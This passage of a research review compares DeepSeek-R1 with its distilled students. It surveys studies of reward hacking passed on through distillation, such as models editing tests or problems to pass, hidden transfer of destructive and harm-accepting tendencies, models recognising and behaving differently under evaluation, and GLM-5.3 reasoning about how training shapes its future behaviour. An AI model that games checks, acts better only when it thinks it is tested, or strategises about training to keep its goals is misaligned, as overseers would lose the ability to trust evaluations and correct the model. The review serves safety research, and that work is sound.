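RL probably teaches a model to cheat only if the check rewards cheating and the model already cheats at least occasionally when RL starts, since RL can only reinforce behavior that the model samples. Distillation can give a student that initial tendency to cheat.

### Copying a teacher that sometimes cheats

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how a student learns to reward hack. The model is given an arithmetic puzzle in which it must combine the given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, it can reach 25 from 3, 5 and 10 with (10 × 3) − 5. The puzzle comes as two program files, one containing the problem with a blank for the solution and the other containing the test. The model must return both files, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by changing the problem or the test.

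The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. A response counts as a hack if the proxy reward is 1 but the true reward is 0.

The teacher was o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 of its solutions, with summaries of its reasoning, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This filtering resembles weak RL with the test as the reward, so it keeps any solution that passes, including hacks. About 1.2% of the remaining traces, fewer than 200, were hacks. Without being asked to, o4-mini occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution.

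The researchers compared two training procedures for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the first, eight models were trained with RL on the proxy reward, without SFT first. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, while the others got better at the puzzle. In the second, the models that had not learned to hack were trained with SFT on o4-mini's traces before the same RL.

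After SFT, the students almost never hacked, but several began to within 100 steps of RL. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80–90% during training. In the final test, Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 96.3% of its responses when it always chose the most probable next token, and in 85.0% when it sampled at random. Honest performance fell as hacking spread, so hacking was replacing an ability the models already had.

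A further test shows that the hacks in the traces, not SFT itself, were responsible. The researchers removed every hack from the training data, repeated SFT on Qwen2.5-7B and ran the same RL. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model's true success rate rose to about 78%, the highest of any countermeasure they tried.

The traces may also have determined how the students cheated. After SFT and RL, Qwen2.5-7B nearly always changed the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, trained only with RL, always changed the problem. The two models differ in size as well as training, so this comparison is less conclusive than the one with clean data.

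Students differed in how much hacking they picked up. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero hacking even after SFT on the contaminated traces, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. The share of hacks in the training traces mattered for the small models. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% hacking whether 5%, 10% or 20% of its 2,000 training traces were hacks, but it got there more slowly at 5%. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% when 5% of the traces were hacks and at roughly 45–52% with the larger shares.

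Some of the reward hacking carried over to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues used another language model to judge how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a standard set of short coding tasks, were hacks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 3% before any training to 38% after RL. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after SFT and reached 17% after RL. These shares are approximate because the judge's agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial. The prompt also encouraged the model to focus on the test by telling it that only passing would earn a reward.

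### Why a student can look honest

Khalifa and colleagues found that after SFT, the students behaved almost entirely honestly but had a much stronger latent tendency to hack than before. In other words, exploits would appear more readily if someone trained the students further or changed the prompt.

A student that copied the teacher exactly would also cheat "almost never," because the teacher cheated in about 1.2% of its attempts. A low exploit rate after SFT therefore doesn't show that the student failed to inherit the teacher's habit.

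The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain how RL makes such a rare habit dominant. Suppose a student hacks in 1.2% of its attempts and, as in this experiment, makes eight attempts at each problem. About 9% of these groups of eight will contain at least one hack. If the other seven attempts fail, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, leaving aside the reward for correct formatting. The hack's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = 2.65, so the update strongly raises its probability. This will happen most on problems the student can't solve, which are also the ones where o4-mini tended to cheat.

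If a model has never seen a hack and would hack only once in ten million attempts, it will almost certainly never hack during the RL run, which contains at most about 160,000 attempts. RL will then have no hacks to reinforce. Raising the rate to one in a hundred would hardly change the student's everyday behavior, but it would give RL hacks to reinforce.

DeepSeek gave its six students no RL, so any tendency they inherited in this way would still be latent. Other developers have since used these students as starting points for RL, producing models such as JustRL-1.5B. If one of them began to hack during that training, the RL would have revealed the tendency, but the distillation data could still be its source.

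### When students know how to cheat but don't

A student can also learn how to exploit a check without becoming inclined to do so. EleutherAI switched from RL to SFT, using examples of cheating from a collection of about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. It trained models on 371 examples covering 13 of the types and tested them on the other 13.

Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B were about equally able to cheat, but GPT-OSS-20B was much more likely to do it without being told to. When prompted to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited the check in about 25% of cases, while Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%.

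All of these training examples were exploits, compared with 1.2% in the o4-mini traces, yet Qwen3-32B still seldom cheated unprompted. How much a student cheats therefore depends not only on how much cheating is in its training examples but also on its earlier training, perhaps including how strongly it associates cheating with being asked to cheat.

A comparison of R1 with its students should measure how often each model exploits checks when nobody mentions exploits, and how often it does so when told to look for them. If a student exploits checks less often than R1 in the first case, it may lack the skill or the inclination. If it matches R1 in the second, lack of skill can't be the reason. The students have several different base models, so they may also differ from each other as much as they differ from R1.

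### Traits that the traces don't show

In the experiments described so far, some training examples contained cheating. Other researchers have asked whether a student can inherit a trait that never appears in its training traces. If so, removing every visible hack from R1's traces would not guarantee that the student doesn't cheat.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting a file it could have archived. This teacher model then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as recording test results. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete" or "remove". They trained a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the remaining plans and gave it 100 tasks for which both destructive and harmless actions were plausible.

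The student chose a destructive action first in an average of 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The three runs, which used different random seeds, gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. When the researchers removed one suspicious plan from the training data for the 8.8% run and retrained, the rate rose to 27.8%. The experiment is good evidence that a bias can transfer, but it gives a very imprecise estimate of the bias's size.

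Part of the increase did not come from the teacher's bias, since a student whose teacher was trained on random harmless tasks also chose destructive actions 16.4% of the time. Copying short plans seems to have taught students to act immediately, and immediate actions are sometimes destructive. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher on the original 150 deletion tasks with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one. Its student chose destructive actions 6.9% of the time, which is a better baseline for the effect of the bias.

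The bias was easier to isolate when the tools actually ran and the agent could investigate before acting. In this setting, the biased student took a destructive action first in 24.9% of episodes, compared with 4.9% for the student of the reversible teacher and 3.2% for the original model. It irreversibly destroyed at least one resource in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

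Unlike R1 and its students, the teacher and student in these tests were copies of the same model. Transfer from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-7B was weaker. The student averaged 25.5%, against 16.2% for the original Qwen model, and one of the three seeds fell well below that baseline.

### Correct answers from different teachers

In *Imprinting* (October 2026), Tang and Yen provide stronger evidence of transfer between different base models. They used 22 scenarios to train two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. One version became more willing to accept harm to people in order to achieve its objective, and the other became less willing. The training hardly changed either version's performance on science questions.

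Both versions and the unmodified model then answered the same science, mathematics and engineering questions. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, so the training data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. They trained separate students on each teacher's answers and tested them on ManagerBench, where a model acting as a manager must choose between advancing its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices that each model avoided.

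| Model tested | Harm-accepting version | Unmodified version | Harm-avoiding version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, the teacher | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on that version's answers | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, trained on that version's answers | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The two Qwen2.5-7B students differ by 27.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the two teachers. This trait is closely related to goal-directedness, because accepting the harm advances the model's assigned objective. In this experiment, how often a student put its goal ahead of other people's safety depended on which teacher wrote the science answers it was trained on.

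Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to individual tokens. They gave both teachers the same partial answer and checked whether their next tokens differed. They did at about 2% of positions, often at ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of the training loss narrowed the difference between the two Qwen2.5-7B students from 27.7 to 19.6 points, and between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5. Leaving out the same number of random positions had no such effect. The students' accuracy on new questions hardly changed in either case, so the tokens where the teachers differed contributed little to the skill.

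The difference between students remained after another model rewrote the answers. On-policy distillation also transferred the trait, even though the teacher only scored text the student had written. Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance was 35.8% with the harm-avoiding teacher and 28.4% with the harm-accepting one.

The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen used a Mistral model as the teacher, and Granite students of that teacher showed little difference. The students also didn't refuse harmful requests any more or less consistently, so they had inherited a particular way of making trade-offs rather than a general level of caution.

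### Is reward hacking the kind of trait that transfers?

Some traits hardly transfer through text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger, such as a particular number or combination of common words. With the most effective trigger, the teachers refused at least 99% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' ordinary responses refused in no more than 3% of triggered cases. When students instead learned to match the teacher's full next-token probabilities on the same kind of prompts, the rate rose to between 19% and 85.5%, depending on the student.

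The same researchers found that knowledge of a benchmark did pass through text. They trained teachers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, then trained students on those teachers' answers to unrelated requests. The students' average GPQA score rose from 26.3% to 31.1%. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that benchmark training changes a teacher's output at many positions, while training on a trigger barely changes the output when the trigger is absent. Dang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. One of their teachers learned to act destructively only after a certain phrase, and its students didn't inherit the behavior, although that teacher's bias was also weaker.

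Whether a student picks up reward hacking from honest traces may depend on how general the habit is in the teacher. If the teacher cheats only when it detects a particular kind of flawed check, its solutions to ordinary problems may show no sign of the habit. Yudelson and Ivanov's description of a collection of tricks fits this possibility. But if the teacher has a broader tendency to pass the check rather than do what was asked, that could slightly affect its word choice in every trace. The experiments on hidden transfer tested destructive actions, acceptance of harm, refusals and benchmark knowledge, but not whether a tendency to reward hack passes through honest traces.

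### Which experiment resembles R1's distillation?

The table compares DeepSeek's distillation with the experiments in which a student learned from a teacher's text.

| Case | Training text | Is the trait visible in it? | Teacher and student | Source of the teacher's trait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1's students | About 600,000 correct reasoning traces and 200,000 other samples | Unknown | Different base models | Ordinary training, if the teacher has the trait |
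| Khalifa and colleagues | 15,599 solutions that passed a flawed test | Yes, in 1.2% | Different models | Ordinary training |
| Dang and colleagues | 64 to 245 short plans in the main test | No | Same model in the main test | Deliberate fine-tuning |
| Tang and Yen | Correct answers to science questions | No | Different models | Deliberate fine-tuning |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Responses to unrelated requests | No | Same model family | Deliberate fine-tuning |

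Tang and Yen's experiment is the closest match to the data used to train R1's students, which also learned from correct, ordinary-looking answers by a larger model with a different base. But Tang and Yen deliberately trained their teachers towards opposite extremes, and nobody did that to R1. Their experiment shows that a trait can pass to students through such answers, but it doesn't show that reward hacking passed from R1 to its students this way.

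Khalifa and colleagues' experiment most closely matches how a trait might arise, because o4-mini's cheating came from its normal training and passed an outcome filter. DeepSeek's filter was probably harder to cheat. About half of all the samples were mathematics, which DeepSeek checked against known answers that the model couldn't change, so a lucky guess might pass but a hack like o4-mini's would not. The 211,129 code samples were easier to hack, since a program can pass a test by handling only the cases it covers. DeepSeek does not describe a separate search for such solutions. If 1.2% of the code samples were hacks, there would be about 2,500 of them, but no measurement supports that rate.

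R1-Zero may have influenced the students indirectly. Its outputs were rewritten into the cold-start traces, which shaped Dev1 and then Dev2, the students' teacher. The rewriting may not have prevented this influence, since rewriting did not remove the trait in Tang and Yen's study. R1-Zero and Dev1 also share a base model, which may make hidden transfer easier. But there were only a few thousand cold-start traces, and Dev2 had substantial RL of its own afterwards.

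The 200,000 samples from the DeepSeek-V3 pipeline could have diluted any tendency to reward hack that Dev2 passed on. V3's exploit rate in Thaman's benchmark was very low, even allowing for the doubts about the exact figure. Tang and Yen found that replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unmodified model's answers made a student more harm-avoiding. The mixture in R1's distillation data might reduce reward hacking in the same way.

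A low exploit rate in R1's students before any further RL could therefore mean that they inherited no tendency to cheat, or that the tendency is latent, as it was in Khalifa and colleagues' students before RL. To find out which, researchers could train a copy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's base model on traces from a teacher with no known tendency to hack, then give that model and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the same RL on a flawed check. If R1's student began to cheat much sooner, it would probably have learned something from R1 that its ordinary behavior didn't show.

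## Are distilled models less aware of their situation and of being tested?

A model may also have a low exploit rate because it recognized the test and behaved better than it otherwise would. Situational awareness, one of the four properties on which R1 and its students are compared, can therefore distort measurements of the other three.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a teacher and its student both cheat on 20% of the tasks they believe are real work and 5% of those they believe are tests. If the teacher recognizes 80% of the tests in a benchmark and the student recognizes 40%, the teacher will cheat on 8% of the benchmark and the student on 14%. The student will look less honest, although both models have the same tendency to cheat.

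### How researchers test for awareness

The simplest way to find out whether a model is aware of its situation is to ask it. Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) for this purpose in 2024. Its stages-oversight part has 200 prompts from tests and 200 from ordinary use. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) showed each prompt to a model and asked for a one-word answer, "evaluation" or "deployment".

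Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) had models read transcripts of conversations and score how likely each one was to come from a test. Researchers summarize these scores as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Suppose three tests get scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two real conversations get 0.5 and 0.2. The test has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a test and a real conversation, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

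A third method uses the model's internal activations to distinguish tests from real use. Manek took 203 pairs of short prompts, each with a test version and a real-use version, and subtracted the average activations for one version from those for the other. The difference at each layer is a direction in activation space. A probe then scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction, and an AUROC again summarizes the scores.

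None of these methods shows whether awareness changes what a model does. To test this, researchers change only the framing of a request, for example by adding that the situation is hypothetical or that someone will grade the response.

### What 37 open models could detect

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied all of these methods to open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On 500 transcripts, 24 of 37 models beat chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714. Human annotators had scored 0.819 on this test, and two older commercial models had scored 0.760 (GPT-4.1) and 0.789 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

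A model can have an AUROC above chance and still use a poor threshold for calling something a test. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.676, but it judged 67% of the real conversations to be tests, along with 79% of the actual tests.

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, made the largest difference. It raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, including 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B. These comparisons hold the base model fixed, and instruction tuning usually includes a lot of imitation, so imitation may be enough to improve detection. But base models are bad at answering questions in general, so some of the gain could come from learning to answer.

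Switching thinking on changed the Qwen3 models' scores by less than 0.015, and none of the changes were statistically significant. But this compares each model with and without thinking, not models trained by RL with models trained by imitation.

Qwen3-14B, the best model in the study at detecting tests, is a distilled model. The study also lists Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba trained with RL, among its models. Nayan and colleagues don't report its score, but it apparently scored no higher than Qwen3-14B. If so, distilled models can detect tests at least as well as RL-trained models from the same family. However, the distilled Qwen3 models also had on-policy distillation, which R1's distilled models did not.

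### The missing scores for R1's students

Nayan and colleagues state that their study covered distilled versions of R1, but their detailed list of models includes none, and their tables give no detection scores for any. They didn't test R1 either, so their results can't show how the distilled models compare with it. They did test Llama-3.1-8B, the base model of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which scored about 0.49 on the transcripts. Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored 0.644. Running R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same transcripts would show whether training on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek improved detection as much as Meta's training did.

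The nearest substitute is Microsoft's Phi-4 family. Microsoft trained the larger reasoning version largely on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini and the smaller one largely on traces from R1. The table gives Nayan and colleagues' probe results on part of SAD.

| Model | AUROC at the best layer | Average over all layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | 0.791 | 0.505 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.714 | 0.563 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.788 | 0.482 |
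| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.751 | 0.545 |

At the best layer, both reasoning versions score lower than the models they came from, but averaged over all layers, both score higher. Since the direction of the effect depends on how the results are summarized, they don't support a claim that training on traces reduces awareness. The scores also come from probes, which may detect something other than awareness.

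### Recognizing a test or only its format

Test questions often differ from ordinary messages in having numbered options, labels such as "Problem" and "Answer", and a formal style. A model could do well on SAD or on transcripts by recognizing this format, without knowing that someone is testing it.

Devbunova (2026) built a dataset that separates a prompt's style from whether it is part of a test. Some prompts look like benchmark questions and others look casual, and both styles occur in tests and in ordinary use. For instance, a student who pastes an exam question into a chatbot is sending a benchmark-style prompt in ordinary use.

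When Nayan and colleagues ran 32 models on these 5,733 prompts, most of the apparent awareness disappeared. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's AUROC fell from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both recognized over 90% of the benchmark-style tests, but they also mistook nearly all of the benchmark-style prompts from ordinary use for tests. Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, one of the smallest models, had the highest AUROC, 0.622. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, it classified only 41.7% of the prompts correctly, so even this score is doubtful evidence of awareness.

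Rewording SAD prompts also had erratic effects. A neutral paraphrase significantly lowered accuracy in 13 of 36 models, and some of the others improved. Nayan and colleagues' figures for one rewrite are inconsistent, with Gemma-3-1B-Instruct losing 4.5 percentage points in one table and gaining 15.8 in another.

Nayan and colleagues argue that the model's activations still carry a real signal after the prompts are rewritten. They trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's activations for the original SAD prompts and tested it on rewritten ones. The model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. However, these rewrites added the same text before or after every prompt and left the prompt's own style intact, so a probe that had learned to detect style would also have kept working.

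One of Manek's results also supports this. The best probe for Qwen2.5-14B was in the first layer, where the network has done little to combine information from different words. A signal that early probably reflects which words and symbols a prompt contains rather than an understanding of the situation, although Manek suggests that larger models represent the overall context early.

### How R1-Distill-Llama-8B responded to a hypothetical framing

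Nayan and colleagues tested whether R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model distilled from R1, behaves differently when a task is presented as real rather than hypothetical. They gave it 2,587 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task both ways.

| Measure | Real (%) | Hypothetical (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear refusal | 16.5 | 10.7 |
| Partial refusal | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Compliance | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| Ambiguous response | 72.1 | 77.6 |
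| Reasoning mentions signs of a test | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning mentions a hypothetical | 12.0 | 23.3 |

The student refused less often when the task was hypothetical, but it hardly complied more often. Most of the drop in refusals was matched by a rise in ambiguous responses, which made up over 70% of the total in both versions. References to a test rose by only about 2 percentage points, less than half the drop in refusals, so stated awareness of being tested can't explain most of the change.

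A model might also reasonably treat a hypothetical request as less dangerous without suspecting that anyone is testing it. Nayan and colleagues ran this experiment on neither R1 nor Llama-3.1-8B, so we can't tell whether distillation made the student more or less sensitive to framing.

Their larger experiment shows how hard such changes are to interpret. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, with several framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests on average. Telling them the situation was real lowered this to 12.2%, and telling them a grader would assess the response lowered it to 13.2%. If the models had been behaving well only for tests, these two framings should have had opposite effects. Perhaps both made the models more careful.

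The results also depended on the scoring method. A language model judge found 21 significant effects among 140 combinations of model and framing, while a keyword search found one. Any comparison of R1 with a student should therefore use the same judge for both and check the judge's decisions by hand.

### Can awareness change the other results?

Nayan and colleagues also changed the internal signal directly, by adding the direction that separates tests from real use to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers. Shifting the activations towards "evaluation" raised the model's rate of harmful compliance by 7.5 percentage points, or 15 of 200 requests. Adding a random direction of the same size did not. So the signal, whatever it represents, can influence behavior, but here it made the model behave worse on requests it presumably classified as a test.

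The better a model was at recognizing tests in transcripts, the less the framing of harmful requests affected it (correlation −0.79). The correlation remained after the researchers accounted for model size, and it was the only significant one of the 15 between their measures. A model's transcript score didn't predict its score on Devbunova's prompts or the strength of its probe signal. Correcting R1's exploit rate for awareness would therefore require measuring whether R1 recognizes the benchmark used to calculate that rate, because a general awareness score isn't a reliable substitute.

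### Does awareness grow with size?

Size could also explain a difference in awareness between R1 and its students. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that awareness follows a power law, rising predictably from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Nayan and colleagues found a much weaker trend on transcripts, about 0.07 in AUROC for each tenfold increase in size. Manek found no consistent trend at all:

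| Family | Parameters (billions) | Probe AUROC | Correct when asked (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, because they suspected that these models had seen benchmark data in training. Manek checked this on SAD and found that the Qwen models couldn't complete questions from memory any better than the other models, and that they predicted SAD questions less well than similar ones from a comparison set. This weakens the case for excluding the family, though it doesn't rule out every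 kind of contamination. Chaudhary and colleagues also had few sizes for most families. They had only two sizes of Llama, for example, so they couldn't have detected a rise and fall at sizes in between.

Their measure may also favor large models. They took the layer where the probe's AUROC was furthest from 0.5 in either direction, and larger models usually have more layers, which gives more chances of an extreme value. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. In Nayan and colleagues' probes of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the best layer reached 0.860, while the average was 0.556.

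Even studies that use the same method disagree. Manek's probe signal falls from the 2-billion- to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, whereas Nayan and colleagues' signal rises, in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions. The power law is therefore a poor basis for predicting R1's awareness. The transcript trend would put a 671-billion-parameter model about 0.14 above a 7-billion-parameter one, but only if it continued far beyond the sizes that Nayan and colleagues tested.

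### What reinforcement learning added to o3

OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026) tracks how o3's reasoning changed during training. Metagaming here means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. In one example, a model given an impossible programming task reasons about whether hidden tests will expose its workaround.

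The researchers examined a period of capabilities-focused RL before any safety training. During it, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests. The model never wrote this on capability tests, so it wasn't just making the claim on every test. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

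Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. The increase did depend on incentives. In another scenario, the model talked about evaluation more and more as training went on when the researchers told it that a high score would block its deployment, but not when they told it that a low score would.

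This is good evidence that RL can make a model think more about how others will judge its work. It is weaker evidence about R1, whose RL consisted mainly of single questions with no files, monitors or graders to investigate. OpenAI didn't train a student on o3's traces, so we don't know whether a student would have picked up the habit.

A distilled model could pick up its teacher's awareness of being tested only superficially. A student trained on traces that often mention graders might learn to mention them whether or not it can tell when one is present. If it did so in 20% of tests and 20% of real conversations, counting those remarks would make it look highly aware, but they would not help distinguish tests from real conversations, and an AUROC based on them would be 0.5. Researchers should therefore run both the student and its teacher on real conversations as well as tests.

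A model may also be aware of oversight without mentioning it in its reasoning. Between the end of this RL and o3's release, metagaming in the log scenario fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model's motives changed or it only stopped writing about oversight. A distilled model's reasoning might likewise leave out oversight because of how DeepSeek selected and edited the traces.

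The effect on behavior also varied. Misaligned actions stayed common in many scenarios even as metagaming increased, although earlier work on o3 had found that recognizing an alignment test changed how often the model misbehaved. So even if R1 turned out to be more aware than its students, we couldn't assume that its results on other tests were too favorable.

### Reasoning about one's own training

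A model can also be aware that its present actions may shape its future behavior. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, report such reasoning in a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In transcripts from routine tests that didn't mention training, GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

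Apollo detected this in only about one or two runs per thousand, according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Misaligned!* (2026). It matters because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. In the examples Højmark and Newman describe, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe it was protecting goals its developers wanted.

Their best guess, based on reading transcripts, is that the reasoning grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during RL. There is no distilled counterpart to test this against. If a student of GLM-5.3 never reasoned this way, that would fit their explanation, but it could also mean that the traces it was trained on happened to contain no examples. If the reasoning appeared in one or two traces per thousand, a collection as large as DeepSeek's would contain roughly 800 to 1,600 examples for a student to copy.

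Copied reasoning of this kind might not be true of the student. A student that has had only SFT would be wrong to write that rewards had shaped its habits, because that is true of its teacher instead. DeepSeek's distillation data raises a similar problem, since it included answers from the DeepSeek-V3 pipeline to questions about the model itself. A fair test of a student's situational awareness would use questions about facts that differ between the student and its teacher, such as size, base model and training, and count an answer as correct only if it is true of the student.

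## What do comparisons of DeepSeek-R1 with its own students show?

R1's students solve fewer problems than R1 and write reasoning with a similar structure. Whether they are less goal-directed is unknown, because the published comparisons don't measure it. A short literature search found no study that gave R1 and one of its students the same agent task, or that compared how soon they give up, whether they use hints, or how often they cheat. None of the studies of persistence, reward hacking and awareness described in earlier sections tested both R1 and one of its students.

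Cost may be part of the reason. In DeepSeek's instructions, R1 runs on 16 H800 chips, while the smaller students can run on one.

### How far apart are they in capability?

*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for R1 and all six students on the same tests of mathematics, science and programming. For AIME 2024, it gives the accuracy of a single answer and of a majority vote, which takes the most common of 64 answers to each problem. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems that are easier than AIME's, and Codeforces is a programming-contest site that gives competitors ratings similar to those used in chess.

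| Model | AIME, single answer (%) | AIME, majority vote (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Codeforces rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 2029 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 1633 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 1691 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 1481 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 1205 |
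| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 1189 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 954 |

With majority voting, R1 and the 70B student each get 26 of the 30 AIME problems right, and the 7B student gets 25, even though its single answers are right far less often than R1's. The 7B student can therefore solve most of the problems, but not reliably.

Dividing the single-answer score by the majority-vote score gives 0.92 for R1, 0.87 for the 32B student, 0.67 for the 7B student and 0.55 for the 1.5B student. This ratio looks like the capability-conditioned score of Everitt and colleagues, with the majority-vote score as the ceiling, but it is better evidence that small students are unreliable than that they use less of their ability. A vote mainly removes random slips, and a model that tries as hard as it can will still slip in a long calculation. The ratio also tends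 to rise with the student's size, as we would expect if small students fit their teacher imperfectly.

### How ReJump represents reasoning

*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared R1's reasoning with that of its 14B and 32B Qwen students and of the Qwen2.5 models those students were trained from. It used MATH-500 and the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.

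Zeng and colleagues turn each trace into a tree. Each node is a partial solution, and an edge connects it to the step it builds on. The reasoning is a route through the tree, and each move is a calculation, a check of earlier work, or a return to an earlier node to try something else. The researchers call these moves "jumps" because a move can land far from the previous node.

Suppose a model has the numbers 2, 8, 10 and 10 and reasons as follows:

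1. It divides 10 by 10 to get 1.
2. It adds 8 to get 9.
3. It multiplies by 2 to get 18, which is wrong.
4. It goes back to the point where it had 1.
5. It adds 2 to get 3.
6. It multiplies by 8 to get 24.
7. It checks this answer against the original numbers.

The tree has six nodes: the starting numbers, the division, and two branches of two nodes each. The route has eight moves, because the method counts the final check as a move back to the start and another to the answer. Zeng and colleagues calculate six metrics from such a route:

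| Metric | Definition | Value in this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solution count | Number of different attempts at a full solution | 2 |
| Jump distance | Average number of edges between one attempt and the next | 4 |
| Success rate | Share of attempts that are correct | 1/2 |
| Verification rate | Share of moves that check earlier work | 2/8 |
| Overthinking rate | Share of attempts made after the first correct one | 0 |
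| Forgetting rate | Share of traces in which the model works out the same attempt again | Not a forgetting trace |

A longer jump distance means broader exploration. If the model had restarted from the four original numbers with 10 + 2, the distance would have been 6.

Two further measures compare traces from different models. Tree similarity is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of nodes one would have to insert or delete to turn one tree into the other, and n is the number of nodes in the larger tree. A model that went straight to the answer would have a four-node tree, so its similarity to the six-node example would be 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. Jump similarity compares how often one type of move follows another, such as a check after a calculation. Neither measure compares the content of the steps.

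Zeng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the trees and moves. On 82 Game of 24 traces with known trees, its extractions had an average similarity of 0.94 to the correct versions on both measures. This test was somewhat favorable because Gemini 2.5 Pro had also drafted the traces, which people then corrected. On MATH-500, human reviewers accepted 81% of its first extractions from R1's reasoning. They did not review extractions from the students' reasoning, so we don't know whether the method works as well on the students as on R1.

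### Do the students reason like R1?

The table shows how similar each student's reasoning was to that of its own base model and to R1's.

| Test and measure | 14B student and its base | 14B student and R1 | 32B student and its base | 32B student and R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500, tree | 0.724 | 0.728 | 0.745 | 0.716 |
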